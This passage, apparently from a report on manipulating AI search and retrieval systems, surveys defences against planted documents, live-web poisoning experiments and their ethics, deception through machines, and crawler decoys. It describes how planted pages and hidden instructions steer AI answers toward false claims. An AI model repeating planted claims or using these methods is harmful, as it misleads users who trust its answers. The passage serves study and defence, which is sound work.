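*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document changes the internal state of a second network and discards the documents whose effect differs most from the majority's. With one planted text among ten, attacks succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions, compared with 24% to 65% without a defence. With four or more planted texts, false answers outnumbered correct ones. The method took about 1 second per Natural Questions query, compared with 3.15 seconds for RobustRAG and 0.49 with no defence. Quan and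 colleagues call its accuracy on clean questions competitive, but with Llama 3.1 8B, one of their three models, accuracy on clean HotpotQA questions fell from 76% to 61%.

ShieldRAG drafts an answer from each retrieved document, then searches the collection again for evidence on each draft, excluding documents it has already used. The model then weighs the new evidence alongside what it learned in training. Wei and colleagues compared ShieldRAG with earlier defences on 100 HotpotQA questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and five retrieved documents. The earlier defences included Astute RAG, which reconciles the documents with the model's own knowledge, and TrustRAG, which does the same after removing clusters of suspiciously similar texts.

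| Defence | Correct with no planted texts | Attack success: one planted text | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 33% | 64% | 88% |
| RobustRAG | 43% | 22% | 43% | 84% |
| Astute RAG | 63% | 11% | 14% | 44% |
| TrustRAG | 57% | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| ShieldRAG | 63% | 9% | 10% | 14% |

RobustRAG fails badly, as expected from the way it counts votes. The other three defences do better, partly because the model could already answer many of the questions. Without any documents, Llama 3.1 8B got 56% of these questions right, and GPT-4o got between 82% and 94% across three question sets. A defence can therefore do well on such questions by relying less on the documents. When Wei and colleagues removed the step that uses the model's own knowledge, ShieldRAG's rate with five planted texts rose from 14% to 21%, though the model could still draw on that knowledge indirectly. ShieldRAG's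 design also makes it slow, since with five documents it can need 13 model calls where an undefended system needs one.

Attack success rates can also be a misleading measure of a defence. Dahal and Xiong gave a Llama 3 8B system one planted text per HotpotQA question and searched its answers for the false claim. By that measure, their version of TrustRAG made no net difference, because the claim disappeared from 20 answers and appeared in 20 others. When they read those 40 cases, they confirmed 16 of the 20 apparent successes but only six of the 20 apparent failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the answer mentioned the false claim to question or reject it. When a model was used to check whether answers endorsed the claim, TrustRAG reduced false answers from 35 to 11 out of 100.

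Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence increased its endorsements of the false claim, as scored by the same judge, from 35 to 61 out of 100 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Similar warnings had helped the newer research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested, so the effect may depend on the model. Operators should test such an instruction before relying on it.

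### When the manipulator adapts

Most tests use attacks that predate the defence, which makes the defence look better than it would against an attacker who has studied it. A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem because it covers any text the attacker could write, as long as the attacker controls few enough passages. Other defences need to be tested against attackers who know how they work.

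Wei and colleagues let a manipulator who knew ShieldRAG's filtering thresholds revise the planted texts up to ten times per question. The attack's success rate rose from 20% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 56% to 51%. Against RAGSentinel, informed manipulators raised their success rate on HotpotQA from 8% to at most 11%. Both results are encouraging, but the tests did not cover the strongest possible attacks. The manipulator facing ShieldRAG concentrated on one filter and ignored the later stages, and those facing RAGSentinel could not query the network it uses to compare documents. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that defending against a manipulator with that access remains an open problem.

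Wang and colleagues repeated their warnings to search agents over three rounds, and the manipulator revised its strategies after each round. GLM-5.1's accuracy on HotpotQA questions recovered from 30% to 82% after the first warning and stayed at 78% or higher. Qwen3-Max received the same kind of warnings but never exceeded 25%, so evidently only some models can adapt to a known opponent.

### Weighing provenance, diversity and age

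Instead of excluding a source, a system can give it less weight. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a reliability score for its type of source:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{similarity to the question} \times \text{reliability of the source type}$$

If an anonymous post has a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5, and a health agency's page has 0.7 and 0.9, multiplying the two scores ranks the agency's page first, at 0.63 to the post's 0.45. This method reduced the retrieval of planted texts in a test on 120 health documents. However, the low-credibility sources in that test were already labelled, and identifying them is the hard part on the open web. *ReliableRAG* (2026) uses a model to estimate credibility instead. It also tests an ideal case in which Wikipedia documents automatically get 10 points and planted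 ones get 1, which shows the most the method could achieve rather than its expected performance.

Researchers disagree about whether search rank is a trustworthy signal. Shen and colleagues rely on it because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting spam. Xiang and colleagues do not use rank or dates because manipulators can influence both. The live experiments lend some support to Xiang and colleagues' view. Planted articles did best on established sites that AI products already cited often, so rewarding a site's reputation could have helped those articles. Rewarding reputation would also make it harder for a new publisher with accurate information to appear in answers.

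Liu and colleagues propose three measures for AI search products, and state that they have tested none of them.

- **Source diversity** would limit how much any one site can contribute to an answer. The cost falls on narrow questions that a single specialist site answers best. The $14 campaign they bought used five different sites, so a limit per site might not have stopped it.
- **Provenance** would count against user-written posts, especially new ones. Honest contributors to forums would lose influence along with the manipulators.
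- **Timing** would flag pages that appear together or that a product cites soon after publication. This might have caught the same campaign, but genuine breaking news also produces many new pages at once. It would do nothing about a page as old as the Reddit joke behind Google's glue advice.

Another suggested defence is to warn users when an answer relies heavily on very recent pages or on sites where anyone can post. Nobody knows how often any of these signals would be wrong.

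Combining defences seems sensible because each catches different texts. *Semantic Chameleon* reports that, in a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences, combinations worked better than single methods but still let some attacks through. The drawbacks of each defence also add up, because a question has to pass every filter before the user gets an answer.

### What product makers have said

Companies' accounts of their own protections are hard to compare with these experiments. For example, when Google announced limits on satire and user-written content after the glue answer, it gave no figures for how much manipulation those limits stop or how many useful pages they exclude.

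Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the makers of all ten products they tested. The makers of ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Doubao, Qwen and Kimi acknowledged the report and indicated that they would consider it in future development.

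## Whether researchers may plant false pages on the live web

Companies that run AI search products generally do not let outsiders change what those products retrieve. A researcher who wants to know how ChatGPT or Perplexity treats a new false page therefore has to publish one and wait for the product to find it. But anyone can read a live page, and the product may repeat the false claim to people who never agreed to be in an experiment.

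The expected harm to these strangers is roughly

$$\text{expected harm} \approx N \times p \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of strangers who ask a question that the page answers, $p$ is the chance that the product repeats the claim to them without a warning, and $h$ is the average harm to someone who receives it. Researchers can reduce $h$ by choosing a trivial subject, and $N$ by inventing a name that nobody else will look up. They cannot reduce $p$ without spoiling the experiment, because $p$ is what they want to measure. In the data-void study by Guerra and colleagues, it was 21.6%, so if 100 strangers had asked similar questions, about 22 would have received a false claim without a warning. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues, who posted invented articles on other people's websites, estimate how many strangers did ask.

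### The Menlo Report

The usual ethical guide for this kind of work is *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. It adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to medical and behavioural research, to research on computers and networks, keeping Belmont's three principles and adding the fourth one below.

- **Respect for persons:** People take part voluntarily and with informed consent. Researchers also respect people who are not the targets of the research but are affected by it.
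- **Beneficence:** Researchers avoid doing harm, and weigh the probable harms against the probable benefits.
- **Justice:** The burdens and benefits of research fall fairly on different groups.
- **Respect for law and public interest:** Researchers check the relevant laws, are open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

US rules for federally funded research protect "human subjects", meaning living people about whom researchers collect either data through interaction or identifiable private information. A stranger who reads a planted page probably isn't one, because the researchers collect nothing about that person. *The Menlo Report* instead bases the need for ethical scrutiny on whether research could harm people, including those who aren't its subjects. By that test, a planted page needs scrutiny even if the experiment records only machine output.

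Researchers can't ask a planted page's readers for consent because they don't know in advance who those readers will be. An ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform people afterwards. A page about an invented keyboard probably meets the first three conditions, but researchers who don't know who read it can't inform those readers individually.

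*The Menlo Report* suggests that a service provider can sometimes consent on its customers' behalf. An AI company could agree to a period of testing without learning which pages the researchers had planted. If it knew which pages were false, it could filter them out, and the results would no longer describe its ordinary product.

### What the three teams chose

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech altered search results before they reached the team's own agents, instead of publishing false pages. They called publishing poisoned content on the live web "ethically unacceptable" because it would pollute the public information environment. Taken literally, this rules out even a page about a keyboard that does not exist. That seems too strict for one page, but it makes more sense as a rule for a whole field, since many teams could each leave a little false material online.

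The other two teams published false material and tried to limit the harm.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Guerra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| False material on the live web | None | At least 110 articles, plus 13 bought posts | 56 pages |
| Where it appeared | Only in the team's own agents | Mostly on other people's websites | On sites the team controlled |
| Choice of subjects | Included risky ones, such as medical supplements | Excluded whole areas, including health and politics | Screened each claim |
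| Removal | Not needed | Deleted its own posts, asked others to delete the bought ones | Took the sites offline |
| Reports to AI companies | None described | All ten, about the main findings | OpenAI, about exposed search records |

Because Zhang and colleagues used a simulation, they could not test whether an edited page would change a report from Gemini or OpenAI's agent, but they could study medical supplements, which would have been dangerous to test live. The live studies tested real products, but only with claims that the researchers considered safe. No study has measured how often a commercial product finds a seriously harmful planted page on the web and repeats its claims, though this figure would matter most to the public.

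### Choosing harmless subjects

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University excluded health, finance, politics, public safety and anything aimed at vulnerable people. They avoided impersonating real people and used institutions that clearly did not exist. An outsider can easily check these rules, and they kept $h$ low.

Even so, strangers could have found some of the articles while looking for real information. The team's travel articles took opposite sides on the same little-known destination, so a traveller might have planned around whichever one a product cited. The team left out claims about visas, safety and medical matters, so the likely harm was a disappointing trip. Students choosing a career might also have asked whether AI will replace junior programmers and been given evidence the researchers had made up. The articles gave no direct advice, but a false statistic can still influence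 a decision.

In Guerra and colleagues' study at New York University Abu Dhabi, two researchers drafted the claims and the others voted independently on each one. The whole team then met three times to settle the list. They rejected, for example, an invented medical regimen and conspiracy theories that overlapped with existing ones about vaccine side effects. They did not promote the pages.

The screening still let through several claims that Fudan's rules would have excluded.

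| Invented claim | Answers in which the page appeared |
|---|---|
| A hair tool cures headaches | 8 of 9 |
| A therapy quickly improves gut health | 5 of 9 |
| A start-up has released a drug that reverses ageing | 3 of 9 |
| Audits of election technology allow hidden vote manipulation | 0 of 9 |

The team had decided to avoid actionable medical advice and drug recommendations. A page can describe a therapy without recommending it, but someone with frequent headaches might not notice the difference. The election claim is also hard to reconcile with the team's aim not to reinforce existing conspiracy theories. It appeared in no answers, probably because it was on one of the new sites whose pages never surfaced.

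Including health did provide some useful evidence. The team found no reliable sign that the products resisted false health claims more than other false claims, although the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. Fudan's experiments could not have shown this. The benefit of the NYU approach came with a small rise in $h$, and the team could probably have got most of that benefit without the election claim.

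### Taking the material down

Deleting a false page may not end the risk right away. Doubao was still citing Liu and colleagues' deleted articles when their test ended four days after the deletion, so a reader who asked a relevant question in that time could have received a false claim that the researchers had already withdrawn.

The team planned for some of this. It logged every post, watched for people resharing the material, and added disclaimers to posts it could still edit. It also asked all ten products about the topics again after the clean-up, but the paper's ethics section does not give the results. The weakest part of the plan was allowing up to four weeks after each phase to delete the articles. The team could have deleted them as soon as it had collected the last answer without harming the experiment.

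Guerra and colleagues took all their sites offline when the study ended, but that would not delete any copies that crawlers had already collected for training. AI companies' crawlers did reach the team's older site. The team had also told ChatGPT not to train on their conversations, but that setting does not cover the planted pages. There is no evidence that any model learned from these pages, and 56 pages would be a tiny part of a model's training data.

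The 13 posts that Liu and colleagues bought were much harder to withdraw. The commercial provider controlled the accounts, so the researchers could only ask it and the host sites to delete the posts. They were honest in recording which posts remained reachable instead of assuming that the requests had worked, but they could have foreseen the problem before paying. It would have been sensible to buy the posts only if the provider agreed to remove them on request.

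The researchers also deceived the provider about their purpose. The pretext seems defensible, because asking openly for help with an experiment might have changed how the provider behaved, and the posts concerned a harmless imaging technique. Under *The Menlo Report*, however, an ethics board may require researchers to debrief people they have deceived. The team's ethics section mentions deletion requests but not a debriefing. Telling the provider the truth afterwards would not have affected the results.

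### An invented disease

As a safeguard, researchers could state on the page that its contents are false, but an experiment with an invented disease suggests that this protects people less than one would hope.

In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented "bixonimania", a skin condition supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, a site for papers that have not been peer-reviewed. Osmanovic Thunström confirmed the experiment in an interview with Scientific American, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She had also mentioned the disease in blogs. She wanted to show her students how internet material ends up in language models.

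Osmanovic Thunström left clues that should have been obvious to a careful reader. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots suggested the disease anyway. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, ChatGPT might have mentioned it to someone with sore, itchy eyes. Osmanovic Thunström said the disease came up only after the user had ruled out common conditions such as allergies.

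A peer-reviewed paper then cited one of the fake studies and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. The preprints have since been taken down, but that does not correct other people's papers that repeat the claim.

The case is good evidence that people who read an AI answer may not see a source document's plain statement that its content is false. It does not clearly show whether the chatbots learned about the disease in training or found it by searching. Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. Still, people with real eye symptoms could have received the false diagnosis, and those disclaimers did little to protect them.

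Labels are still worth adding after an experiment. If the researchers replace a false page with a correction at the same address, a reader who follows an old citation finds an explanation instead of a missing page. A product that visits the page again may also pick up the correction. But few readers open citations, so the correction would reach only some of the people who saw the false claim.

### Reddit and Linux

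Two earlier experiments caused much bigger disputes, and both involved deceiving people who were giving their time to an online community.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its moderators only after the experiment. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the rules, but this advice was not binding. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

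In 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes, which they called "hypocrite commits", to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on. They wanted to see whether reviewers would catch the flaws, and said they had stepped in before any flawed code became part of Linux. They had not asked an ethics board beforehand, and the university's board later decided that the work was not human-subjects research. In April 2021, a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned the university from contributing, and maintainers had to recheck its earlier contributions. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

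Planting a page about an invented keyboard is much milder than posing as a rape survivor to someone discussing a personal opinion. The page does not single anyone out, and most people will never see it. The earlier experiments were easier to put right, though, because the Zurich and Minnesota researchers knew whom they had deceived and could contact them, while the readers of a planted page are unknown.

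The Linux case is more relevant to Fudan's experiments than to NYU's. Liu and colleagues put most of their articles, and their earlier test posts, on sites that other people run and moderate. They say they tried to follow the sites' policies, but they do not claim that the sites approved the study. Their account of disclosure mentions the ten AI companies but not the sites that hosted the articles. Guerra and colleagues used sites under their own control, so they did not take up moderators' time and could remove every page themselves, but they could not study what happens when a stranger posts on a popular forum.

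Getting permission from the host site could solve part of this problem. A site's management could approve a test without telling its moderators, much as companies hire security testers without warning all their staff. This would respect the people whose work the experiment depends on, but readers would still have no chance to consent.

### What an ethics board can add

None of the three teams mentions review by an ethics board in its ethics section. The teams may have consulted one without saying so, and a board might have decided that their work did not involve human subjects. Journalists work under different rules, and the BBC reporter who planted a false ranking on his own website did not need a board's review.

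An ethics board's approval alone is weak evidence that an experiment is ethical. *The Menlo Report* warns that boards often lack technical expertise and may wrongly exempt computer research that carries a real risk. The earlier disputes support this concern. In the Linux case, the board decided that the study involved no human subjects, and in Zurich, the committee gave sensible advice that the researchers did not fully follow.

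A board can still be useful because it has no stake in the results. An outsider might have asked Guerra and colleagues why they needed a claim about election fraud, or asked Liu and colleagues how they would remove posts published by someone else. Researchers who have spent months designing a study may overlook such questions.

### Publishing the methods

A study of manipulation can also cause harm by teaching readers how to do it, even if the study is only a simulation. Cornell's decision not to publish false pages therefore does not remove this risk.

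Liu and colleagues give three reasons for publishing: companies already sell this kind of manipulation, defenders need measurements more than manipulators do, and without the measurements nobody can judge how serious the problem is. The first reason is fairly convincing, since the team bought a working campaign for $14. But it does not justify publishing everything, because a manipulator who can buy a service may still benefit from learning how to run a better one. The team seems to accept this, and has withheld its templates for writing articles and other tools that would make misuse easier.

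Guerra and colleagues released their code and collection of pages. They acknowledge that describing what makes an attack succeed may help attackers, but argue that the findings will help companies design safer products. Open materials let other researchers check the results and test defences on the same pages. But the false texts remain available after the sites have gone, and a reader who finds one outside its research context might believe it. A middle course would be to give the full collection to researchers who ask for it and publish only a few labelled examples. Cornell's team says its attack prompts and code are available to reviewers.

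Security researchers usually report a flaw to the company responsible and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. This works well when there is something specific to fix. While collecting data, Guerra and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT's website exposed internal details of its searches, and reported it. OpenAI first classed the report as informational, then acknowledged that it had exposed some of the details by mistake and said it was removing them. OpenAI has no comparable way to repair a data void. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues argue that research agents are vulnerable because they use the same public pages that make their answers helpful. Researchers who wait for a complete fix might therefore never publish.

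The response to Cornell's first draft suggests that publication can help defenders. After the draft became public, several online communities reported being targeted by manipulators and changed how they moderated posts. The publicity may also have given some sellers the idea, and nobody has measured which effect was larger. But the moderators said the attempts were already under way, so withholding the draft would not have protected their communities.

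### Testing without misleading strangers

Researchers can learn something about live products without adding false pages to the web. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues tested AI search products on spam that other people had already published. This method gives researchers less control over the comparison because they cannot choose what the existing pages claim or where they appear.

AI companies could offer a better option by letting approved researchers insert test documents into the results of searches the researchers run themselves. The product would process the false document as usual, but no other user could receive it. Researchers could then test dangerous claims about medicines or elections on the products people use, which neither simulation on open-source agents nor live publication allows. They would still need live pages to measure how quickly a product finds new material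 and how long it keeps citing deleted material, but those pages could be harmless or even true.

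## When publishers and site owners deceive through machines

Researchers who plant false pages eventually reveal what they did, but companies that write for AI search products rarely have a reason to. Many would deny that they deceive anyone, since their pages may contain nothing false and perhaps only machines read them. Whether they are right depends on what deception is and whether a person can deceive someone through a machine.

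### What counts as deceiving someone

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition says that a person lies only if they believe a statement is false and make it to another person, intending that person to believe it. Under this definition, nobody can lie to a robot, but people can lie to each other through a machine, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine.

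A seller's false page about an invented supplement differs somewhat from the cash machine case. The machine collects answers for the bank, whereas a parent who asks an AI product about the supplement never asked the seller anything. The entry accepts that people can lie to a general audience, as in a magazine advertisement, so the seller's page probably counts as a lie if anyone can read it. Text that only crawlers can see is harder to classify.

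The broader concept of deception avoids this difficulty. To deceive is traditionally defined as to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deception doesn't require an addressee, so a criminal who knows the police are tapping his phone can deceive the officers listening in. It doesn't require a false statement either. Someone can deceive with a command, or with a true statement chosen to create a false impression, which philosophers call paltering. A hidden instruction to a model can therefore deceive the user even though it is not a lie.

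Later definitions help with cases that are common on the web. One, from the philosopher Thomas Carson, covers people who neither believe what they say nor believe it is false. It would apply to a publisher who has a language model write hundreds of product claims and checks none of them.

Another requires the deceiver to create the evidence for the false belief. In the entry's example, Andrew deceives Ben about vampires in England if he writes a book that claims to prove they exist, but not if he gets Ben to read somebody else's book. If an AI answer repeats a claim from the seller's page, the seller created the evidence, even though the model chose the sources and the wording. If the answer misstates an honest page, the publisher deceived nobody.

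Passing a false claim through a language model does not seem to excuse the publisher. When a company lies to a journalist, the journalist is the first person to believe the claim, but if a language model has no beliefs, that person is the reader. The AI company may have been careless in passing the claim on, but that doesn't make the publisher's act less deceptive.

Deception also has to succeed, unlike lying, so a planted page that no reader believes is only an attempt.

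### Four kinds of writing for AI search

**Clear formatting and true statistics** are normally honest. A company that adds headings and accurate figures to a page makes true information easier to find, even if its only motive is to appear in AI answers. But true statistics can still be used to mislead. Suppose a lender states that 98% of customers would recommend it, but it surveyed only people whose loans it approved. If the page explains this and the model omits the explanation, the reader gets a false impression that the lender did not intend. But the lender is deceiving the reader if it puts the explanation far down the page because it expects the model to omit it.

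**Undisclosed self-praise** often takes the form of a "best of" list in which a company ranks itself first. The company may sincerely believe it is the best, so users are more likely to be misled about whether someone independent made the list. A visitor to the company's blog can see who wrote it, but an AI answer may repeat the ranking without naming the author. One way to judge such a list is to ask whether the company would still publish it if every AI answer named the author.

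**Invented reviews** are deceptive even when the product is good, because they lead readers to believe that a real customer had the experience described, when the writer knows this is untrue.

**False facts** are the clearest case of deception when the publisher knows they are false or doesn't care. A seller who sincerely believes a supplement cures headaches is harder to judge. Many philosophers think deception has to be intentional, so they would say this seller misleads customers without deceiving them. The distinction doesn't help the customer, which is one reason consumer law pays less attention to intent.

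### The argument over optimisation

A practitioner might defend GEO by saying that companies have always adapted their writing to the way people find it. If customers now ask AI products for recommendations, a company that ignores those products leaves the answer to depend on its competitors and on what the model learned about the market in training.

Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Navigating the Shift* (2026), put 1,000 requests for product and service rankings to Google and four AI systems. They compared the sites each AI system cited with those in Google's top ten. Of all the sites in either list, the average share that appeared in both ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. A company that ranks well on Google may therefore be missing from the pages an AI product cites. Famous brands also have an advantage because GPT-4o knew them from training. On average, 16%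 of the names in its rankings of well-known brands appeared in none of the retrieved text. A new company can't change what a model has already learned, so it has to work on the pages the model retrieves.

Critics can also cite a result from the same study. When the Toronto researchers changed only the order of the retrieved snippets, lesser-known names moved an average of 4.15 places in GPT-4o's rankings, compared with 2.30 for well-known ones. If the order of the evidence can move a local law firm four places, readers can learn little about the firm from a higher position. GPT-4o is now outdated, and newer models may rank more consistently.

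Some of the strongest criticism comes from inside the search industry. The consultant Lily Ray worries that a single answer has replaced the list of links. She told the BBC that users should assume they are being manipulated until better systems exist, Ticong reported. Harpreet Chatha, who runs another consultancy, warned that bad answers could lead people to take harmful medical advice or unknowingly break a local law. Both sell advice on search and benefit if clients see their competitors' methods as disreputable, but their warnings are consistent with the experiments on live products.

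These criticisms apply mainly to false or disguised content. A separate complaint about honest GEO is that answers may come to favour whoever spends most on it. That would be unfair to small companies and unhelpful to users, but it would not be deception, and the same complaint applies to conventional search optimisation.

Independent media and review sites supplied 65% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's sources for questions about consumer electronics, compared with 41% of Google's. This gives companies a reason to seek honest press coverage, but also to publish advertising disguised as independent coverage.

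### Google's rules

On May 15, 2026, Google extended the wording of its spam policies to AI answers. According to Search Engine Land's comparison, the old definition covered techniques used to deceive users or manipulate Google into ranking content highly, and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google called this a clarification, and PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) also notes that it introduced no new rules.

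Several of the existing rules bear directly on misleading AI products. Google prohibits:

- cloaking, which means showing search engines different content from what people see, in order to manipulate rankings and mislead users
- text hidden from visitors solely to manipulate search engines
- large numbers of pages made mainly to manipulate rankings
- sites that impersonate a business or give false customer-support contacts.

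Sites that break Google's policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. But most of the listed practices concern how a page is made or presented, and a single well-written page with a false claim may show none of those signs. The general ban on deceiving users would still cover that page, but Google would first have to discover that the claim was false.

Self-serving lists are a good test of enforcement. In April 2026, a Google spokesperson said the company knew about such low-quality lists and had protections against common forms of manipulation in search and Gemini, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026). The statement does not show how many such lists still get through. Google's rules also apply only to Google, so a page it removes can remain available to AI products that use a different index. The $14 campaign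 that Liu and colleagues bought targeted Chinese products, where these rules would have made no difference.

### Consumer law in the United States and Europe

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which includes a general ban on deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that any particular customer believed the claim. This standard is easier to meet than the philosophical definitions, so a regulator could act on a planted page without collecting the AI answers that repeated it.

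The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, is more specific. It bans reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. It also bans companies from presenting a review site they control as independent when the site covers their own products. Each knowing violation can carry a penalty of more than $50,000.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading practices that are likely to cause the average consumer to make a buying decision they otherwise wouldn't. Factually correct information can still be misleading under the directive, so the ban covers some palters. An annex lists practices that are always unfair, including posing as a consumer and, since May 2022, submitting false consumer reviews or paying someone else to do so.

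| Practice | US law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Clear formatting and true statistics | Lawful unless the overall impression misleads | Lawful unless the overall presentation misleads |
| Self-praise disguised as independent | Banned on a company's own "independent" review site, and otherwise judged under the general test | Always unfair if the company poses as a consumer, and otherwise judged under the general test |
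| Invented reviews | Banned by the 2024 rule | Always unfair |
| False facts about a product | Deceptive if likely to affect consumers' choices | Misleading if likely to affect a buying decision |

Neither law requires the consumer to read the company's page directly, so an unlawful claim should not become lawful just because an AI product relays it. The case is harder when a page clearly discloses its author but the AI product's answer omits the disclosure. A court would have to decide whether to judge the page or the answer, and whether the publisher or the AI company was responsible for the omission. These laws also concern commerce, so they offer little protection against a political website or a hoax about the president.

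Neither the FTC nor a European authority appears to have brought a case over a page written to mislead an AI search product. The FTC's nearest case was its 2024 action against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate detailed reviews from very little information. The FTC alleged that this gave users the means to deceive, but it set the resulting order aside in December 2025. The case therefore offers little guidance on whether the companies that sell GEO would be liable for their clients' claims.

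### Decoys for crawlers

Site owners also deceive through machines to deter copying. They use crawler decoys, which are false or useless content that they serve to automated visitors. The owner wants to waste the time of a company taking the site's content without permission, and has no interest in what the public believes.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced one of the best-known examples, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025. When this feature detects a crawler that ignores a site's instructions not to copy it, it adds hidden links to a series of AI-generated pages. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) gives two reasons for using these decoys instead of blocking the crawler. Blocking alerts the operator, who can then change tactics, while decoys use up the crawler's resources without an obvious warning. Decoys also help identify crawlers,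 since a person is very unlikely to follow four hidden links in a row.

Serving these decoy pages is an attempt to deceive the crawler's operators, because the pages are meant to make them think they are collecting the site's real content. The pages do this without false facts. Cloudflare states that it bases them on real scientific information irrelevant to the site, to avoid spreading misinformation. The philosophical definitions show that such decoys can be deceptive, but not that using them is wrong. The site owner has a reasonable defence, since the crawler's operators could avoid the decoys by following the site's instructions.

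That defence does not extend to bystanders. A model might learn from the decoy pages, or an AI product might retrieve one while answering a question, and the product's users have done nothing to the site. Cloudflare could also flag many requests by mistake. AI crawlers made more than 50 billion requests a day to its network, just under 1% of the total, which implies over 5 trillion requests a day. If every site used the feature and Cloudflare wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the other requests, about 500 million requests a day would get decoy links. That error rate is only an illustration, since Cloudflare's announcement doesn't give one, but it shows why the decoys need to be harmless even when they reach the wrong visitor.

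### Google and the rank trackers

A more disputed case began in September 2026. Rank trackers are companies that search Google automatically to record where their clients' websites appear. Several of them reported that Google was sending them results pages that looked normal but had the usual websites replaced. In October, *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers* (Montti, 2026) suggested that Google might be doing this to deter AI companies from copying its results.

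The main evidence is *Poisoned Google SERPs* (search engine results pages), by the rank tracker Nozzle. Nozzle identified the sites that usually appeared for each search between August 20 and September 9, then counted a page of results as poisoned if fewer than half of those sites appeared anywhere in the results. Of the results it collected between September 13 and October 21, 22.6% had a poisoned first or second page, compared with 0.28% before. In one example, a search for companies that provide local search optimisation under another firm's brand returned a steakhouse in Jackson Hole and the US government's website, but none of the nine usual sites.

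*Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds* (Rijo, 2026) reported Nozzle's earlier figure of 8.0%. The later figure is higher because Nozzle started counting the second page of results, which was affected one and a half times as often as the first, and added later days on which the rate rose again. The increase therefore does not mean that the problem nearly tripled in two weeks.

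Other trackers found the same pattern with different methods. DemandSphere reported wrong results in 11% of its daily checks (Rijo, 2026, *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks*). AccuRanker counted a first page as poisoned only if it shared fewer than half of its sites with both the day before and the day after. On October 24, its worst day, 40% of its first attempts on desktop were affected. It also found that identical searches made at the same moment could return different pages depending on the browser session, which ordinary changes in ranking would not explain.

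These companies all have a commercial interest in blaming Google for their faulty data, but their agreement makes it fairly likely that Google treats suspected robots differently. Google's purpose is less certain, and it had made no public statement by late October. Schwartz (2026), in *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now*, assumed that Google was targeting AI scrapers and that rank trackers were affected incidentally. In December, Montti (2026), in *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*, connected the swaps with Google's reports on fighting distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's output. This connection makes the motive more plausible but does not confirm it. Google might also be giving suspected robots a cruder search that uses less computing power. That would mislead the trackers, but it would not be deception if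 Google did not intend them to believe the results.

Google does have grounds to protect itself. Its spam policies forbid automated rank-checking without permission, so the trackers knew they were breaking its rules. Google also argues in *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping* that scrapers take material it licenses from others and give websites no choice about being scraped.

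Some of the harm falls on people who have not scraped anything. When Nozzle's results were poisoned, the site a client was tracking was missing from the top ten 60.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% before September 13. The client could easily spend money fixing a site that had nothing wrong with it. AI users might also be affected if their product relies on scraped Google results. Nozzle found that social sites and forums often replaced the usual sites, and these are the pages strangers can most easily edit. A measure against scraping could therefore make an AI product easier to manipulate, though nobody has tested this.

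### Keeping decoys away from ordinary readers

The most important choice is whether the decoy text is true. Cloudflare helps keep its decoy pages out of conventional search results by marking them as not to be indexed. But the decoys are meant for crawlers that ignore a site's instructions, and those crawlers may ignore this marking too. If such a crawler supplies an AI product, accurate text is the main protection left for the product's users. A site owner who served false medical facts instead could mislead people if detection ever failed or any crawler passed the text on.

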